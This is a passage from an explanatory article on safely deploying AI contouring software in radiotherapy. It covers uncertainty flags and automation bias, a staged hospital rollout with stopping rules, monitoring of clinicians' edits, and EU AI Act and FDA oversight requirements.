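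Changes in the separate figures can also be detected with far fewer errors. By a rough calculation that treats every error as independent, about 80 unflagged errors per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, while detecting a rise in the total from 80% to 81% would take about 25,000 errors per condition. A small study could therefore find no overall change despite a large improvement for one group of errors and a large loss for another.

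Counting all errors equally can also overstate the benefit of flags. At 80% coverage, clinicians without flags miss 16 of the 80 errors the flags would cover and 4 of the other 20. With flags, they miss 4 and 8, respectively. The total falls from 20 to 12, but missed errors outside the flags double. If an unflagged error does three times as much harm on average as a flagged one, the benefit disappears. This could happen if the flags mostly mark small deviations along the edge, while the unflagged errors include missed lesions.

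### From old scans to routine use

A hospital can introduce the tool in five stages and stop at any point where the results are poor.

1. **Retrospective check.** Staff run the tool on the hospital's own past scans and compare its errors with its flags. They choose a threshold and measure coverage on scans they did not use to choose it. The scans should include unusual anatomy and every scanner in use.
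2. **Reader study.** Clinicians take part in the crossover experiment. If the coverage from the first stage is below the break-even point from this one, the hospital should improve the flags before going further.
3. **Silent running.** The tool assesses new patients' contours, but clinicians don't see the results.
4. **Limited use.** A few clinicians see the flags for one or two structures, under stopping rules.
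5. **Monitored routine use.** The hospital tracks edits and regularly checks some contours independently.

The installation also needs testing. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that six hospitals have installed to run imaging models. The same model gave different results with different versions of a common programming library, so the team now sends ten test scans with each model, which each hospital can use to check that its copy gives the expected output.

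Silent running shows how many patients the tool would flag each day and how often it would fail to run, which can't be learned from a collection of selected scans. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 analyses failed over about six weeks in 2026, all because the imaging study didn't contain the kind of images the model needed. Silent running also lets the hospital compare the map with edits that clinicians made without seeing it, but it can't show whether the map saves time or makes clinicians less careful.

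Limited use is the first stage that can affect treatment, so the hospital should write the stopping rules beforehand. For example, it might hide the flags if peer review finds two serious errors that clinicians approved in unflagged regions, or if coverage in a sample of recent patients falls below the break-even point. Colleagues should review every contour at this stage, preferably without seeing the flags.

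*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting this kind of small study in live care. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop its 27 items. Researchers should report which version of the software they used, how they trained the users, any changes during the study, and how often and why users disagreed with the system. They should also report errors, any harm to patients and how users' performance changed with experience.

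A study can follow DECIDE-AI and still be unable to detect over-reliance. The guideline makes a comparison group optional because early studies are usually too small to measure effectiveness, and it leaves out trust because there is no generally accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues stress that the guideline covers how to report a study, not how to run one. A hospital that wants to measure reliance therefore has to add those measurements itself.

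### Monitoring edits

PACS-AI can record every change a clinician makes to a contour, together with the version of the model that drew it. Kadoury and colleagues consider this more informative than asking whether the clinician agrees. Ratings are also incomplete, since clinicians in Montreal rated only 14.9% of the models' reports over 13 weeks. Of these ratings, 78% were positive, but clinicians looked more often at flagged cases and cases where they disagreed with the model, so the ratings give a biased estimate of accuracy. PACS-AI could log edits for every patient, but its segmentation models have not yet completed prospective testing on the platform.

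Logged edits still need careful interpretation. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, suggests tracking a model's Dice score and the time clinicians spend adjusting its output. If the Dice score rises and adjustment time falls although the model hasn't changed, clinicians may be relying on it too much. They may also have stopped making needless edits, or the department may be seeing easier cases.

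To check whether clinicians are missing errors in the model's contours, a hospital could ask a second clinician to contour a random sample of patients from scratch. It could also hide the uncertainty map for one randomly chosen patient in ten. If clinicians correct more errors outside the flagged regions when the map is hidden, the flags are probably making them less careful there. A department that treats 1,000 patients a year and contours 2% of them a second time would get only 20 independent contours a year, so it would also need to follow up individual errors found in peer review.

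Coverage can fall even if clinicians don't change how they work. In the invented example, a new scanner that reduced coverage from 80% to 50% would turn a gain of eight percentage points into a loss of 2.5 points. When a PACS-AI model breaches its performance limits, the hospital tests it again in silent mode and goes back to an earlier version if the problem remains. A contouring department could do the same, and repeat the retrospective check after any change of scanner, protocol or model.

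### Rules in the EU and the US

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Contouring software will usually be high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

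These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports. According to FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, the deadline for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 does not specifically require an uncertainty map or a confidence score. A manufacturer could use one to help clinicians interpret a contour, but could also choose other means. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for automation bias unequally between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. Providers must make it possible for users to be aware of the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since clinicians in earlier experiments followed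 wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device, even if a clinician reviews every result. Its 2024 guidance covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each one. Kadoury and colleagues say that PACS-AI's versioned labels, with criteria for updates set in advance, are the kind of documentation the FDA requests in this guidance. A plan might, for example, allow a manufacturer to change the threshold for a red flag. Tests on stored scans could show how many more errors would be flagged at the new threshold, but only a study with clinicians could show whether they still look for errors that aren't flagged.
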